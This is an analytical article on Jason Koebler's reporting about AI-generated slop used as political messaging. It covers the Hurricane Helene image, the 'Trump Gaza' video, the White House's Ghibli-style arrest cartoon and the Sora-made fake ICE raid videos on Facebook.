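# Jason Koebler on AI slop as political messaging by Trump and the White House

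## What Koebler means by AI slop, and the Hurricane Helene image

AI slop is low-effort text, images or video that people make with AI and publish in bulk for attention or money. Jason Koebler, an American technology journalist, has written about it since December 2023, when it was mostly Facebook spam. By the autumn of 2024, supporters of Donald Trump were sharing similar AI-generated pictures as political messages. In Trump's second term, the White House posted slop of its own, and Koebler's colleague Matthew Gault argued that it had become the administration's official look.

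Koebler founded 404 Media, an independent news site, with fellow journalists Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox. Before that he spent six years as editor-in-chief of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, according to *How AI is Threatening the Future of Media* (2026), the Los Angeles Public Library's notice for a panel on which he spoke.

Definitions of slop differ mainly in which problem they emphasize. Live Science's *AI slop is on the rise* stresses quality, describing slop as low- to mid-grade material, often made with little regard for accuracy. Koebler cares more about the quantity and the work it makes for everybody else. In 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*, from May 2026, he writes that his mind has turned into "the AI police". He switched off a tax podcast he had followed for years because the phrasing of the introduction made him wonder how much of it a chatbot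 had written. On a baseball forum he has read for decades, a poster gave an absurd recovery time for an injured player and then admitted that the figure came from an AI. Most of this is not slop in the strict sense, since neither the podcaster nor the forum was posting AI content in bulk, but it shows how his view has widened. He once had to ask friends to send him examples, and a few of them sent real art and photographs they thought were fake. Now he writes that AI content is unavoidable and that everyone online is constantly checking for it.

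### Who makes it, and who pays

Koebler began his 2024 reporting by asking who was looking at this material. For *Facebook Is the 'Zombie Internet'*, an article for 404 Media, he opened two burner accounts with no history. On one, he liked and commented on AI images, and within hours, by his estimate, such images made up at least 80 percent of his feed. On the other, six of the first ten posts he saw were AI spam. The cause was Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the posts a user sees. Mark Zuckerberg had just told investors that it delivered about 30 percent of the posts in the feed.

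Koebler sorted the images he found into "realistic" and "bizarre". A realistic one, an AI-altered photograph of an unfinished deck, had 713 comments, many from people whose profiles suggested they were working carpenters and who were seriously arguing about the joists. Under the bizarre ones, such as the famous Jesus made of shrimp, he found mostly "Amen" and strings of emoji. He messaged about 300 of those commenters and got four replies, one of them a thumbs-up that the sender then withdrew. He concluded that realistic images fool real people, while bots prop up the bizarre ones. The lack of replies is weak evidence that the commenters were bots, since plenty of people ignore messages from strangers, but Koebler had also gone through hundreds of profiles and says he usually does get answers on Facebook. His evidence is stronger for the claim that realistic images fool real people, which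 is the one that matters for politics.

Koebler's August article for 404 Media, *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, covers the people who make the slop. It opens with Gyan Abhishek, who teaches the trade in Hindi on YouTube. Abhishek tells his viewers that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, and that a picture of a man being eaten by bugs, which had 700 likes, must have earned its owner $100. At his own rate it would have earned $70, so his figures are best treated as rough. He also says American traffic pays better. Koebler wrote that the makers live in places like India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, where the payouts buy more. Some make pictures by hand on their phones with free tools, and others run automated operations.

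The money came from Facebook, through what Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* calls the Creator Bonus Program. Accounts that post steadily may be invited to join, and their posts may then earn anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. One spammer showed a podcast host that he had made $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves. Koebler had earlier reported for 404 Media that other pages make money indirectly, by gathering followers and then sending them to scams or websites full of ads.

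Koebler also tried making AI slop himself. He bought guides on the marketplaces Gumroad and Fiverr, along with FewFeed, a program for scraping and automating Facebook. Then he ran a page with prompts from the tutorials, one of which asked for an old woman celebrating her 104th birthday with Jesus. He wrote that he knew the methods worked because he had used them to flood Facebook. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison described the page as unsuccessful. Both can be right if "work" means that Facebook let through a large number of posts, whether or not they found an audience. Meta, Facebook's owner, told Koebler that it encourages creators to use AI for "high-quality content" and acts against inauthentic engagement whether or not AI is involved. Under that policy, a fake image could stay up if its engagement was real.

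### The brute force argument

In March 2025 Koebler brought all this together into a theory in 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*. He starts with an Instagram reel in which a creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then into a nightmarish giraffe. It had 362 million views, many times the total for everything 404 Media had ever published. To explain this, he borrows a term from computer security. A brute force attack guesses a password by trying every possibility. For a four-digit PIN, it tries 0000, then 0001, and so on until one works. The method is stupid, but it works if guesses take little effort.

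Generative AI lets people find out what goes viral by posting in bulk. In a leaked handbook for employees, the YouTube star MrBeast writes of spending years studying what goes viral. He has to, because each of his videos is expensive and a failure wastes that money. Someone with an AI generator can make ten more in seconds and loses nothing when one fails, so it makes sense to post as many as possible. An account can enter hundreds or thousands of posts a day in what Koebler calls the "algorithmic lottery". Most get little attention. When the recommendation algorithm does spread one widely, the maker learns what works and produces copies until it stops working. If the platform changes its algorithm, AI spammers can find what works again faster than people who film things. Koebler concludes that the intended "audience" of slop is algorithms, "not human beings".

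Koebler bases some of this on what spammers themselves say. *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* quotes marketing emails from Daniel Bitton, a 17-year-old who boasts of making eight to ten short videos in under half an hour while others spend five or six hours on one. Because the emails are advertisements, they are poor evidence of his income, though they are decent evidence of his strategy.

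*Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich By Exploiting Disasters*, by Dexter Thomas, another 404 Media reporter, gives a fuller example. Thomas followed an Instagram account, FutureRiderUS, whose AI videos of futuristic motorcycles got 20,000 or 30,000 views each. When Los Angeles caught fire in January 2025, the account posted a burning Hollywood sign, which got a million views. Firefighters rescuing baby animals got 23 million. Over about 24 hours from January 10, its most popular posts drew some 94 million views. Influencers told Thomas that Instagram paid roughly $100 to $120 per million views, so those posts would have earned about $10,000. When views of the firefighter videos slowed, the account dropped the firefighters and kept the animals. As interest in the fires faded, it tried a collage about Gaza. The collage did poorly, and a few hours later the account posted a bear eating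 honey.

Koebler's comparison fits this history well. It explains why the makers need no particular interest in their subjects and why they can be so careless. For example, one of the firefighters seems to push a raccoon back into the flames. The comparison also helps explain the strangeness. In a follow-up quoted in Pixel Envy's *You Are Just a Guest on Meta's A.I.-Filled Platforms*, Koebler says the aim is to make people linger in bafflement or horror, because lingering, commenting and forwarding all count as signals to boost a post.

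That follow-up also exposes a difficulty, because if the signals come from people staring, then people are the audience and the algorithm passes on their reactions. The guessing isn't really blind either. A hacker learns nothing about the right PIN from a wrong one, whereas FutureRiderUS learned a good deal from 23 million views for baby animals. Thomas calls it A/B testing, the marketer's practice of comparing versions, which seems a closer description. In *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, Belshaw quotes a critic who goes further, saying that viral success is hard and takes a feel for the medium, and that content farming is older than generative AI. The Gaza flop suggests that the critic has a point, though someone who can make a video in a few minutes doesn't need much of a feel for the medium.

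"Attack" is the weakest part of Koebler's description, because platforms can profit from slop and even pay for it. Cybernetic Forests' *Slop Infrastructures 5 & 6* notes that slop does the platforms no harm, and that Facebook's monetization program pays for highly engaging posts of any kind. Koebler had reported on these payments himself. His claim that slop has almost entirely drowned out human work also relies on his own feed, which may not be typical because he looks at slop for his job. His burner account had shown how few likes it takes to fill a feed with slop.

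### The girl with the puppy

Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in late September 2024, five weeks before the presidential election. Within days, a picture circulated of a small girl, who did not exist, crying and clutching a puppy in a boat on floodwater. PolitiFact found three versions with different boats, shirts and dog markings, one of which showed the child with a malformed hand. Travis (2024), in *Fact Check*, reported that a detection tool had found "substantial evidence" of AI generation and that the picture appeared in no news coverage of the rescues.

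The image spread first among Trump's supporters. Futurism traced its rapid spread to a post by Buzz Patterson, a conservative writer and former Air Force pilot, captioned "our government has failed us again". The activist Laura Loomer shared it, calling it "so sad". Senator Mike Lee of Utah posted it with "Caption this photo" and, according to the AI Incident Database, deleted it after users pointed out that it was fake. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member from Georgia and a co-founder of Women for Trump, wrote that the picture was "seared into my mind" (Molloy, 2024, *People Are Sharing Fake Hurricane Helene Photos for Profit and Political Gain*).

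Kremer did not delete hers. She wrote that she had no idea of the photo's origin and that "honestly, it doesn't matter", as Huo (2024) reported for NPR in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*. She said she was leaving it up because "it is emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

Koebler built his article on that reply. In 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the 'Fuck It' Era of AI-Generated Slop*, he wrote that the picture was exactly the type of slop he had been watching on Facebook for a year, but that it was new to him to see a certain group of people understand that it was AI-generated and not care. For them, he wrote, "the image captures a vibe that is useful to them politically", namely that Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the federal disaster agency had botched the response and left little girls to suffer.

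Koebler's explanation differs from Futurism's, which treated Loomer and the others as dupes. Kremer's case suggests that both explanations can apply to the same person at different times. She seems to have believed the picture was real when she first posted it, then found after being corrected that she didn't need to believe it. Koebler overstates slightly when he says she knew the image was fake, since she wrote that she did not know where it came from, but his argument needs only the second half of her sentence. Lee fits that argument less well, because a senator who took the picture down evidently still saw some harm in being caught with it. Nobody counted how many of the people who shared the picture responded like Kremer and how many like Lee.

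The researchers in Huo's report mostly share Koebler's sense that accuracy was irrelevant, but they explain it differently. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, who studies online propaganda, compares sharing such images to fandom. People share them to show support for a candidate, and the campaign can then use the images to seem in on the joke. On this view, fact-checks fail because the fans were never making a factual claim. Matthew Barnidge of the University of Alabama sees Kremer's defence as an example of an old philosophical idea, that there is a deeper truth apart from the facts. Emily Vraga, a health communication researcher at the University of Minnesota, says pictures stir emotion before people have time to think, and correcting a detail leaves the larger story intact. Her example is vaccine posts with giant needles, where replying that "the needle is much smaller" persuades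 hardly anyone.

The strongest support for Koebler in Huo's report is a study of fact-checks of Trump. The fact-checks changed what Americans believed about particular facts but not their view of him. However, the study tested statements rather than pictures, and an Australian study found that fact-checks did change how voters felt about their politicians. Eddie Perez, a former Twitter employee who works on confidence in elections, does not think generative AI is worse than many of the other tools for spreading distrust.

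Kremer's defence also appears outside party politics. FutureRiderUS told angry commenters that its invented bears shed light on "the reality of what is happening", the same month it was selling a $19.99 course on going viral. At the Los Angeles panel, which 404 Media (2026) released as a podcast, Thomas recalled that some viewers of the fire videos, when they learned a rescue was fake, replied that it was surely happening somewhere. The panel had seen the same response to fake videos of immigration raids, including from people who sympathize with immigrants.

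### Elon Musk's tiny house

The brute force argument explains why so many pictures like the Helene one exist, but it doesn't explain Kremer, who had a political reason to keep hers. Koebler's next report, 404 Media's *Absurd AI Slop About How Elon Musk Will Fix America Is Megaviral*, dealt with political material whose makers apparently had no politics. It described a Facebook page called Easy Recipes that showed an AI-generated Musk, by then one of Trump's most prominent backers, in front of a tiny house on wheels. The headline gave the price as $6,789, but the tag in the picture read $6,999. The post had 5,800 likes and nearly 2,000 comments, among them "This is a great plan! No more homeless people in America!" and "Elon is amazing! So is Trump!" Other posts credited Musk with a water-powered engine and a flying saucer. The Independent, reporting on Koebler's findings, noted that many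 of these led back to pages in the Philippines and Vietnam.

In August, a spammer told Koebler that "American news" would be next. By the election, Koebler thought admiring pictures of Musk had become the spammers' new winning strategy, as he wrote in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop*. One of the Indian YouTube teachers was by then filling a channel with lessons on "USA CHANNELS". Koebler thought that real people, more than bots, were pushing these posts into other users' feeds. PolitiFact covered the same posts that November and cited DiResta and her fellow researcher Josh Goldstein, who suspected that Facebook's recommendation algorithm partly caused the high engagement with AI images generally. It is impossible to say how far the Musk pictures spread, because before the election Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, the tool outsiders used to track posts on Facebook.

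## The "Trump Gaza" video and the Ghibli-style deportation image

Kremer and Lee had shared a picture made by a stranger. On the night of February 25, 2025, five weeks into his second term, Trump did the same, posting a half-minute AI video about the Gaza Strip on his Truth Social account. A month later, the White House's official X account posted an AI cartoon of a real woman in federal custody.

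### The Gaza video

According to The Independent, the video opens on rubble, with children and gunmen, and the words "What's Next?" appear in red, white and blue letters. The children then run out into a beach resort that The Daily Dot's *Trump's AI-generated fever dream for Gaza Strip infuriates supporters* (2025) likened to a mix of Dubai and Cancún. Elon Musk eats pita and throws banknotes in the air, bearded men dance in bikinis, and Trump lies shirtless by a pool with Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The video also shows a giant golden statue of Trump and a gift shop full of small ones. A dance song with the line "Trump Gaza is finally here" plays throughout.

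Trump had announced the plan behind the video three weeks earlier. At a news conference with Netanyahu on February 4, he suggested that the United States could move the Palestinians elsewhere, at least temporarily, "level the site" and build a "Riviera of the Middle East". Some analysts and politicians compared the plan to ethnic cleansing, and some American allies condemned it.

Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, two Israelis living in the United States, made the video. Their Los Angeles company, EyeMix Visuals, makes commercials partly with AI. In an NBC News interview carried by NBC10 Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators...*, they said they had been testing an AI program called Arcana by trying to finish a video in eight hours. They had no subject until Trump's announcement came on television in the background. Vromen, who directed the 2012 film *The Iceman*, was in Las Vegas, and the joke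 was that Trump wanted to turn Gaza into Vegas. They finished on February 6. Vromen posted the video to his Instagram account, which has 138,000 followers, and took it down about three hours later because some viewers missed the context.

Neither of the video's creators knows how it reached Trump. Vromen had sent an early version to the actor Mel Gibson, whom Trump had named a special ambassador to Hollywood. Gibson told them he had shown some of their other work to people close to Trump but denied passing on this video. Several pro-Israel accounts had also shared it, though NBC News found that it had drawn little attention in the weeks before Trump posted it.

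So Koebler's brute force argument does little to explain this case. The video's makers published it once and withdrew it, and it became famous because the president posted it, not because anyone posted it hundreds of times in the hope that an algorithm would promote it. Because nobody mass-posted it, it is also a borderline case of slop, although eight hours is very little time to make a film with a cast and a song.

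### What the repost did to the joke

Avital and Vromen both call the video satire, but they seem to mean different things by it. Avital called Trump's plan a "megalomaniac idea", according to The Jerusalem Post, and told NBC News he was surprised that Trump would post a scene of himself as a golden statue, "like some sort of a dictator". Vromen thinks the plan is one of the few forward-looking proposals for the region, and said the Gaza in the video was a "gazillion times better than what it is right now". Vromen meant the bearded dancers to mock Hamas, while Avital's idea was that Gaza would be so liberated that it would "become woke".

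Satire of this kind depends on the joke coming from someone other than its target. When two filmmakers showed their friends a golden statue of Trump, the friends could take it as a joke about his vanity. That reading became much harder to sustain once Trump posted the same video himself, unaltered and without a caption. He may have been laughing at himself or baiting his opponents, or he may have liked the statue. He was also the only person involved with the power to pursue the plan, so an exaggerated picture of it could now work as publicity. Pickett's *No more tunnels, no more fear, Trump Gaza is finally here* describes the post as advertising Trump's proposal for Gaza.

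Avital similarly told the Guardian about the "duality of the satire", which depends on the context people bring to it. He and Vromen complained that Trump had supplied no context, and Vromen said that Trump had stolen the work. Their complaint about context is only partly fair, because Vromen wanted Trump to explain that the video had "mixed intentions", including that "maybe there is a vision behind it", which is close to what many people took Trump to be saying. The repost lost more of what Avital meant by the joke than of what Vromen meant.

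It is harder to say what Trump himself meant. AlterNet's *'Insane': Makers of 'Trump Gaza' video say it was 'satire'* describes him as posting the video "unironically". The art magazine Erev Rav sees a strategy that "deliberately collapses distinctions between satire and sincerity". The distinction certainly collapsed, but a post with no caption is weak evidence that anyone planned it. By leaving out a caption, Trump avoided having to choose between the two, whereas Kremer had put her reasons in writing, so people could argue with them.

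Avital came away worried about AI and called for a ban on its political use, as Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video* (2025) reported. He told the BBC that with more than eight hours' work, "in about a week, you wouldn't be able to tell" such a video from real film (Nolan, 2025, *Trump Gaza AI video creators say they intended for it to be satire*). That is a real danger, but here people misjudged who meant the video sincerely, which can happen even when a video looks fake. The OECD's AI incident monitor is inconsistent on this point. In its *Unauthorized AI-Generated 'Trump Gaza' Satire Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2025), one assessment classifies the affair as an "AI Incident" because the video spread without context and caused misinformation, while another classifies it as only "Complementary Information".

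### Who objected to the video

Many of the Palestinians whose future the video depicted had little or no internet access. Anas Baba, an NPR producer in Gaza, showed it to some of them. *Trump's social media video garners pushback from Arabs and Muslims* (McCammon, Al-Shalchi and Baba, 2025) quotes 20-year-old Mohamed Abdelrahman as saying, "We won't be lured by a few statues and money". In Dearborn, Michigan, Faye Nemer, who heads a Middle Eastern and North African chamber of commerce and had voted for Trump, called the video "offensive and counterproductive to peace talks" and asked him to remove it and issue a conciliatory statement.

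Supporters on Truth Social were angry too, though mostly about other things. Some hoped a hacker had taken over Trump's account. Religious conservatives disliked the scantily clad dancer with Trump and the bearded dancers on the beach. The golden statue reminded one of them of the Antichrist, and another, who had backed Trump "since Day 1", called the video filth. The Daily Dot selected these comments, so they show that some supporters objected but not how many. The next morning Trump still had the video pinned to the top of his account.

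In a later essay on slopaganda, meaning AI slop used as political propaganda, Elwan recalls that people online widely reacted more mildly, dismissing the video as ragebait that Trump had posted to anger opponents. Elwan thinks they should have taken it seriously as a picture of colonial redevelopment. Abdelrahman evidently did take it seriously, since he answered it as an offer.

The White House defended the plan but did not address the statue. In a statement quoted by NBC News, deputy press secretary Anna Kelly called Trump a visionary and said Palestinians would be able to "resettle in new, beautiful communities".

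### The woman in the cartoon

On March 25, OpenAI released a new image tool in ChatGPT, and people quickly began using it to redraw family pictures and famous memes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI largely encouraged the craze and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style image of himself his profile picture.

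The White House joined in on March 27 with a cartoon of an immigration officer handcuffing a weeping woman in a hairnet. She is Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a citizen of the Dominican Republic, then 36. The picture shows an arrest, though people often call it a deportation image. According to ICE (2025), the federal immigration enforcement agency, its officers and two other agencies arrested her in Philadelphia on March 12. She was to stay in custody pending a charge of reentering the country after deportation.

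The fentanyl case that the White House kept bringing up dated back to 2019, when drug agents arrested her. She pleaded guilty to attempted possession of fentanyl with intent to distribute and to aiding and abetting. In March 2020, a court sentenced her to a year and a day, and ICE deported her that October.

The White House account had already announced her arrest on March 18 with a photograph and the line "She wept when taken into custody", as Latin Times (2025) reported. The account posted the cartoon as a follow-up, without a caption. Know Your Meme's *The White House's Studio Ghibli AI Deportation Tweet* (2025) reports that the cartoon got over 51 million views and 133,000 likes in a day. One user's disgusted reply, which began "What the fuck can you even say", got 225,000 likes in the same time.

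### Why the style made people angry

Much of the anger was about the style. A Deccan Herald column attributed the Ghibli trend's appeal to the way the films make ordinary things magical and usually make even their villains understandable. The cartoon uses that gentle style for a scene in which the viewer is supposed to enjoy a woman's tears. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by GZERO Media, objected to putting an ICE arrest into "a light-hearted viral trend" and saw in it the "ironic detachment and glee" of internet trolls. Criticism also came from outside the left. UnHerd complained that White House posts looked like the work of right-wing influencers rather than people running a country.

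Bad taste can't be the whole explanation, though. As the Deccan Herald's columnist noted, some of the most popular Ghibli-style images were the most tasteless, including one of the Kennedy assassination. Those were private users' jokes about the distant past, whereas the government was holding Basora-Gonzalez in a cell and mocking her before a court had dealt with the new charge.

The choice of studio added a further grievance, because Ghibli's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, is famous for calling an AI animation "an insult to life itself". Wolfe (2025) mentioned the remark when discussing the cartoon in the libertarian magazine Reason. Koebler, Cole and Maiberg used it in the title of a 404 Media podcast episode, *OpenAI's Studio Ghibli AI Is 'An Insult to Life Itself'*. The episode notes list the topic as Miyazaki "being turned into a meme" and don't mention the White House, so they don't show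 what Koebler thought of the cartoon.

### The aides and their defence

The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls* traced the White House's memes to three young communications staffers. Billy McLaughlin, the director of digital content and a former social media manager for the National Rifle Association, reposted the cartoon on his own Instagram account with the words "Fenty girl bye", apparently a pun on fentanyl and Rihanna's Fenty brand. The other two were Alex Pfeiffer, 28, the principal deputy communications director and a former producer for the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, and Kaelan Dorr, 32, a deputy communications director who had worked on Trump's campaign.

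It isn't publicly known which of them, if any, made the cartoon. The Daily Beast says the creators used ChatGPT, which the timing makes likely. The White House declined to comment on its memes or on McLaughlin. The New Republic later credited the approach to Dorr. The newsletter Garbage Day, also writing later, noticed that Wired had quoted McLaughlin as a former director, and could find no public information on what he was doing by then.

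Pfeiffer and Dorr defended the cartoon under their own names. Pfeiffer wrote that some people were "more upset about a drawing than the poisoning of Americans". Dorr accused the critics of defending someone who "contributed to the murder of Americans by selling fentanyl", which goes well beyond her conviction. ICE described an attempt to possess the drug for distribution and mentioned no deaths. Dorr's accusation also doesn't answer the objection, because a person can want fentanyl dealers in prison and still not want the government to make cartoons of them crying. Dorr ended with "The memes will continue". According to Fortune (2026), he used the line again in January 2026, when the White House posted an altered photograph of an arrested protester.

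### A personal account and an official one

Different people are answerable for the two posts. The Gaza video came from outsiders, and once they had explained themselves, critics could argue about whether Trump had understood it. Nobody had to ask that about the cartoon, because a government account published it about an arrest by the same government, and named officials defended it. Both defences moved from the picture to the policy. Kelly talked about rebuilding Gaza, and Dorr talked about fentanyl.

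The video and the cartoon also had different effects on Trump's own side. In Axios's *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda*, Jacob Neiheisel, a political scientist at the University at Buffalo, said the deportation memes looked cruel but would probably do Trump little political harm, because those who took offence were never going to support him and people in the middle weren't paying attention. That is plausible for the cartoon, which made fun of a convicted criminal whom few of Trump's voters would want to defend. It fits the Gaza video less well, because Nemer had voted for Trump, and so, presumably, had many of those who hoped a hacker had posted it.

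AI also contributed much more to the Gaza video than to the deportation image. Avital and Vromen could not have made a video of a golden city in a day without it. The White House already had its photograph of Basora-Gonzalez and had already invited people to look at her crying, so AI added only the Ghibli style, which made the image part of that week's trend. The same White House staff were also producing this kind of mockery without AI, although Gault's account of Trump's second term in 404 Media's *The AI Slop Presidency* centres on AI images. In February, the White House posted real footage of officers shackling deportees under the title "ASMR", the name of a genre of videos that people watch for soothing sounds. In April, Philadelphia Magazine found Basora-Gonzalez's arrest photograph in another White House post, which warned immigrants that their mugshots might end up on a yard sign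 at the White House.

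## The fake immigration raids on Facebook

In the autumn of 2025, a Facebook account called USA Journey 897 was posting AI videos of immigration raids that never happened. The account has no known connection to the government, but its videos looked a lot like the government's own. Chad Loder, an independent researcher, pointed out the account to 404 Media, where Koebler reported on it on November 12 in *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook*.

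Koebler's first example shows an officer leading a Latino-looking man in a Walmart employee's vest towards a bus, behind a line of other Walmart workers. The officer's vest reads "ICE", but his patch reads "POICE", and the lettering on the bus is "IMMIGRATION AND CERS". Another officer walks off sideways, and one of his legs passes through the other. The poster added two American flag emojis and the word "Deportation". The clip had 4 million views, 16,600 likes and 1,900 comments.

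Some commenters noticed the leg. Many others thought the arrests were real and discussed Walmart's hiring. "Oh, you'll find lots of them at Walmart," one wrote. In another video, a woman screams for her baby while an officer restrains her, and then she appears in the back of a van. That video had only 1,400 likes, but the replies, such as "Take the baby too", were crueller.

The account posted several such videos a day. Koebler wrote that, by Facebook's count, most had at least hundreds of thousands of views and many had millions or tens of millions.

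### What Koebler established and what he inferred

Koebler's evidence that the videos came from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is strong. Sora puts its watermark in three areas of a video, and the poster had laid text over all three. 404 Media made very similar videos with Sora. The style of the account's videos also changed sharply on October 1, the day after OpenAI released Sora 2. Around then, the videos began to show recognizable shops and restaurants, which have since become common in Sora 2 videos.

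The account had earlier posted stolen footage of real police encounters, along with AI videos of muscular men carrying whales or riding tigers. In February 2025 it tried crude deportation videos, in which handcuffed people's arms came off as they stood beside planes, or people vanished through stairs. This fits Koebler's brute force argument quite well, since the account tried many kinds of videos and made more of what worked.

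Koebler found less evidence about the person behind it. The first upload on a linked YouTube page was a real video of a car in Cyprus, so he suggested that the poster may live there, although the Facebook banner showed American and Indian flags. The YouTube page had also carried AI singing competitions in Greek, AI podcasts about women's basketball, AI videos about the health of "Billy Joyel" and tips on delivering food for DoorDash.

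Koebler concluded from this that the poster "does not seem" to have any stake in the United States or in immigration, and was making raid videos because Facebook's algorithm rewarded them and Facebook paid for them. That is the most likely explanation, but it is an inference. Someone who makes videos about Billy Joyel's health is probably chasing views, but may also enjoy the message of the raid videos. Facebook's payments to creators also don't show what this account earned. Koebler's explanation of why the videos spread doesn't depend much on the poster's beliefs, because the algorithm will promote raid videos if viewers respond to them, whatever the poster thinks.

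Koebler also made two claims about the viewers that are harder to support. He wrote that many people "simply do not care if the videos are real", as with AI videos of disasters and of suffering in Gaza. After Hurricane Helene, Amy Kremer wrote that she didn't care where her picture came from, but the Facebook comments are more ambiguous, because somebody who writes "Take the baby too" may well believe there is a baby. He also claimed that such videos "inoculate" people against the horror of what ICE really does. That could be true, but the commenters may have felt the same way before they saw a fake raid.

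Meta did not immediately respond when Koebler asked whether the account broke its rules. *Flood of AI-generated ICE videos risks undermining trust in real footage*, a 2026 Euronews fact-check by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, reports that the videos later disappeared but not whether Meta or the poster removed them. Meta has been willing to leave up AI videos hostile to migrants. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* describes a case in which the board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overruled the company for keeping a deepfake of a British local politician on Facebook. Its reason was that the video contained hate speech against refugees. Under that reasoning, a fake arrest video without such speech might be allowed to stay up, even if it drew many hateful comments.

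### The government's own videos

Koebler wrote that the fake raids had "the general vibe of actual propaganda videos" from ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He had already covered one of those videos in August, in 404 Media's *ICE Propaganda Video That Used Jay-Z Song Hit With Copyright Takedown*. DHS had set real footage of ICE agents training and carrying out raids to Jay-Z's "Public Service Announcement", with the caption "Hunt Cartels. Save America." and the address of a recruitment site. The post got 2.9 million views, and X disabled the video after the copyright owner complained about the music.

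The Washington Post later read thousands of internal messages from ICE's public affairs team for a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *‘It’s a war’*. The team used to put out news releases and public service announcements that few people saw. In Trump's second term, White House aides wanted many videos of arrests. On June 10, 2025, during protests in Los Angeles, an official told colleagues to start "flooding the airwaves" with ICE arrests "per White house direction". Laszlo Baksay, a deputy assistant director, asked whether they had enough material to post every 30 minutes until midnight. ICE's X account, which had posted three times earlier that day, then posted 38 times in 11 hours.

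The team wanted as much content as a slop page, but its staff had to go out and film it, while the person behind USA Journey 897 could produce a fake raid without leaving home. Ten days later an official was complaining that DHS kept "wanting more and more" from very few staff. ICE sent press officers out to film on their phones, and in July someone threw a rock that bloodied one specialist's hand.

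The team was also misleading when it used real footage. In May, Emily Covington, who ran ICE's public affairs, passed on a White House request to re-edit a video of a deportation flight so that it didn't "feature tons of females". In October, officers in Houston arrested more than 120 people, and a video producer warned that some might have no criminal history beyond being in the country illegally. Those people wouldn't fit the slogan the team was promoting, "Worst of the Worst", so it wrote a caption about the danger of "illegal aliens" behind the wheel instead. Covington wanted something more "hard-core" than country music, so the team added a rap song without permission.

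Lubin reported in *DHS is using old videos of chaos and protest* that the Post had found at least six DHS videos in three months that misrepresented where or when the footage was filmed. One clip, labelled New York, showed drug smugglers in the Pacific Ocean in 2019. The White House also posted a video about chaos in Chicago, but viewers noticed palm trees in it, which suggested the footage was from somewhere else. DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said the misleading videos were a small share of the hundreds the department had posted that year. The White House defended the department's videos as "banger memes", according to Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’*.

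McLaughlin also told the Post that the White House had given the DHS and ICE teams "autonomy". The messages make that hard to accept, at least for June 10. A Gallup poll that July found that a record 79% of Americans said immigration was good for the country, and about 62% disliked Trump's handling of it. The poll gives no sign that the videos had won the public over, though it can't isolate their effect and many of them came later.

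None of these examples needed AI, so this kind of propaganda doesn't depend on it. But DHS disclosed in an inventory released in January 2026 that it uses Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe's Firefly for public material, with between 100 and 1,000 licences, according to Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*. It is still impossible to tell which of the department's posts, if any, were made with these tools.

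### Whose message is it?

A viewer on Facebook might see little difference between the fake Walmart arrests and a real ICE video from May, in which agents shove men face down on the street outside a home improvement store in Baltimore. The White House reposted the Baltimore video as an "EPIC Takedown". If the fake video makes much the same impression, one could argue that it is also the administration's messaging.

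It would be a mistake to call the USA Journey 897 videos government messaging, because there is no public evidence that officials ordered, paid for or shared them. Who made a video hardly matters once an official account publishes it. The "Trump Gaza" video also came from outsiders, but Trump became responsible for it when he chose to post it. DHS seems to have done something similar with a video that the Democratic congressman Eric Swalwell called fake. Black Enterprise reported that the apparent creator was shocked to see the government using his joke as a scare tactic.

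The government may still have had some influence on the fakes. Ramesh Srinivasan, a UCLA professor quoted in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), thinks that officials who share AI-generated content invite ordinary people to post more of it. The Facebook account's first deportation videos date from February 2025, the month when the White House posted its "ASMR" video of shackled deportees, and this timing may hint at a link. But deportation flights were in the news anyway, and a spammer who follows the news would have found them without the White House.

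Some private accounts do seem to be campaigning. In December 2025, an X user posted a video of a deportation flight from Minnesota, with a caption celebrating that ICE was sending "so many illegals" home for the holidays. Lead Stories' *Video Of 'Operation Metro Freeze' Deportation Flight From Minnesota Is NOT Real* (2025) pointed out that a Sora watermark appeared within the first second. The post is political messaging on any reasonable definition, but it came from a supporter, not the administration. If Koebler is right about the motive behind the USA Journey 897 videos, they are even further from the administration, because the poster may not care whether anyone gets deported.

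The fakes may not have helped Trump. The commenters under the video of the mother and baby enjoyed it, but many other people would see the scene as an argument against ICE.

AI videos opposing ICE show the problem with judging by resemblance more clearly. Some flatter the New York police, but nobody would call them police messaging for that reason. In December 2025, Lead Stories' *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (2025) traced one clip of New York police arresting ICE agents to an Instagram account called mikewaynedotcom. Its TikTok counterpart had many more, several with the Sora logo. By October 2026, according to URL Media's *Is It Real?* (2026), the Mike Wayne accounts had posted thousands of fake confrontations with ICE and collected tens of millions of views. Whoever runs the accounts did not reply to questions.

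The motive is probably similar on both sides. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told Huamani that most of the ICE fakes likely come from accounts that are "engagement farming", or using popular search terms to get clicks. He suspects that opponents of ICE watch some of them as "fan fiction", or out of "wishful thinking" that the resistance is real. People who read fan fiction know it's made up, but Carrasco believes most viewers can't tell that the videos are fake.

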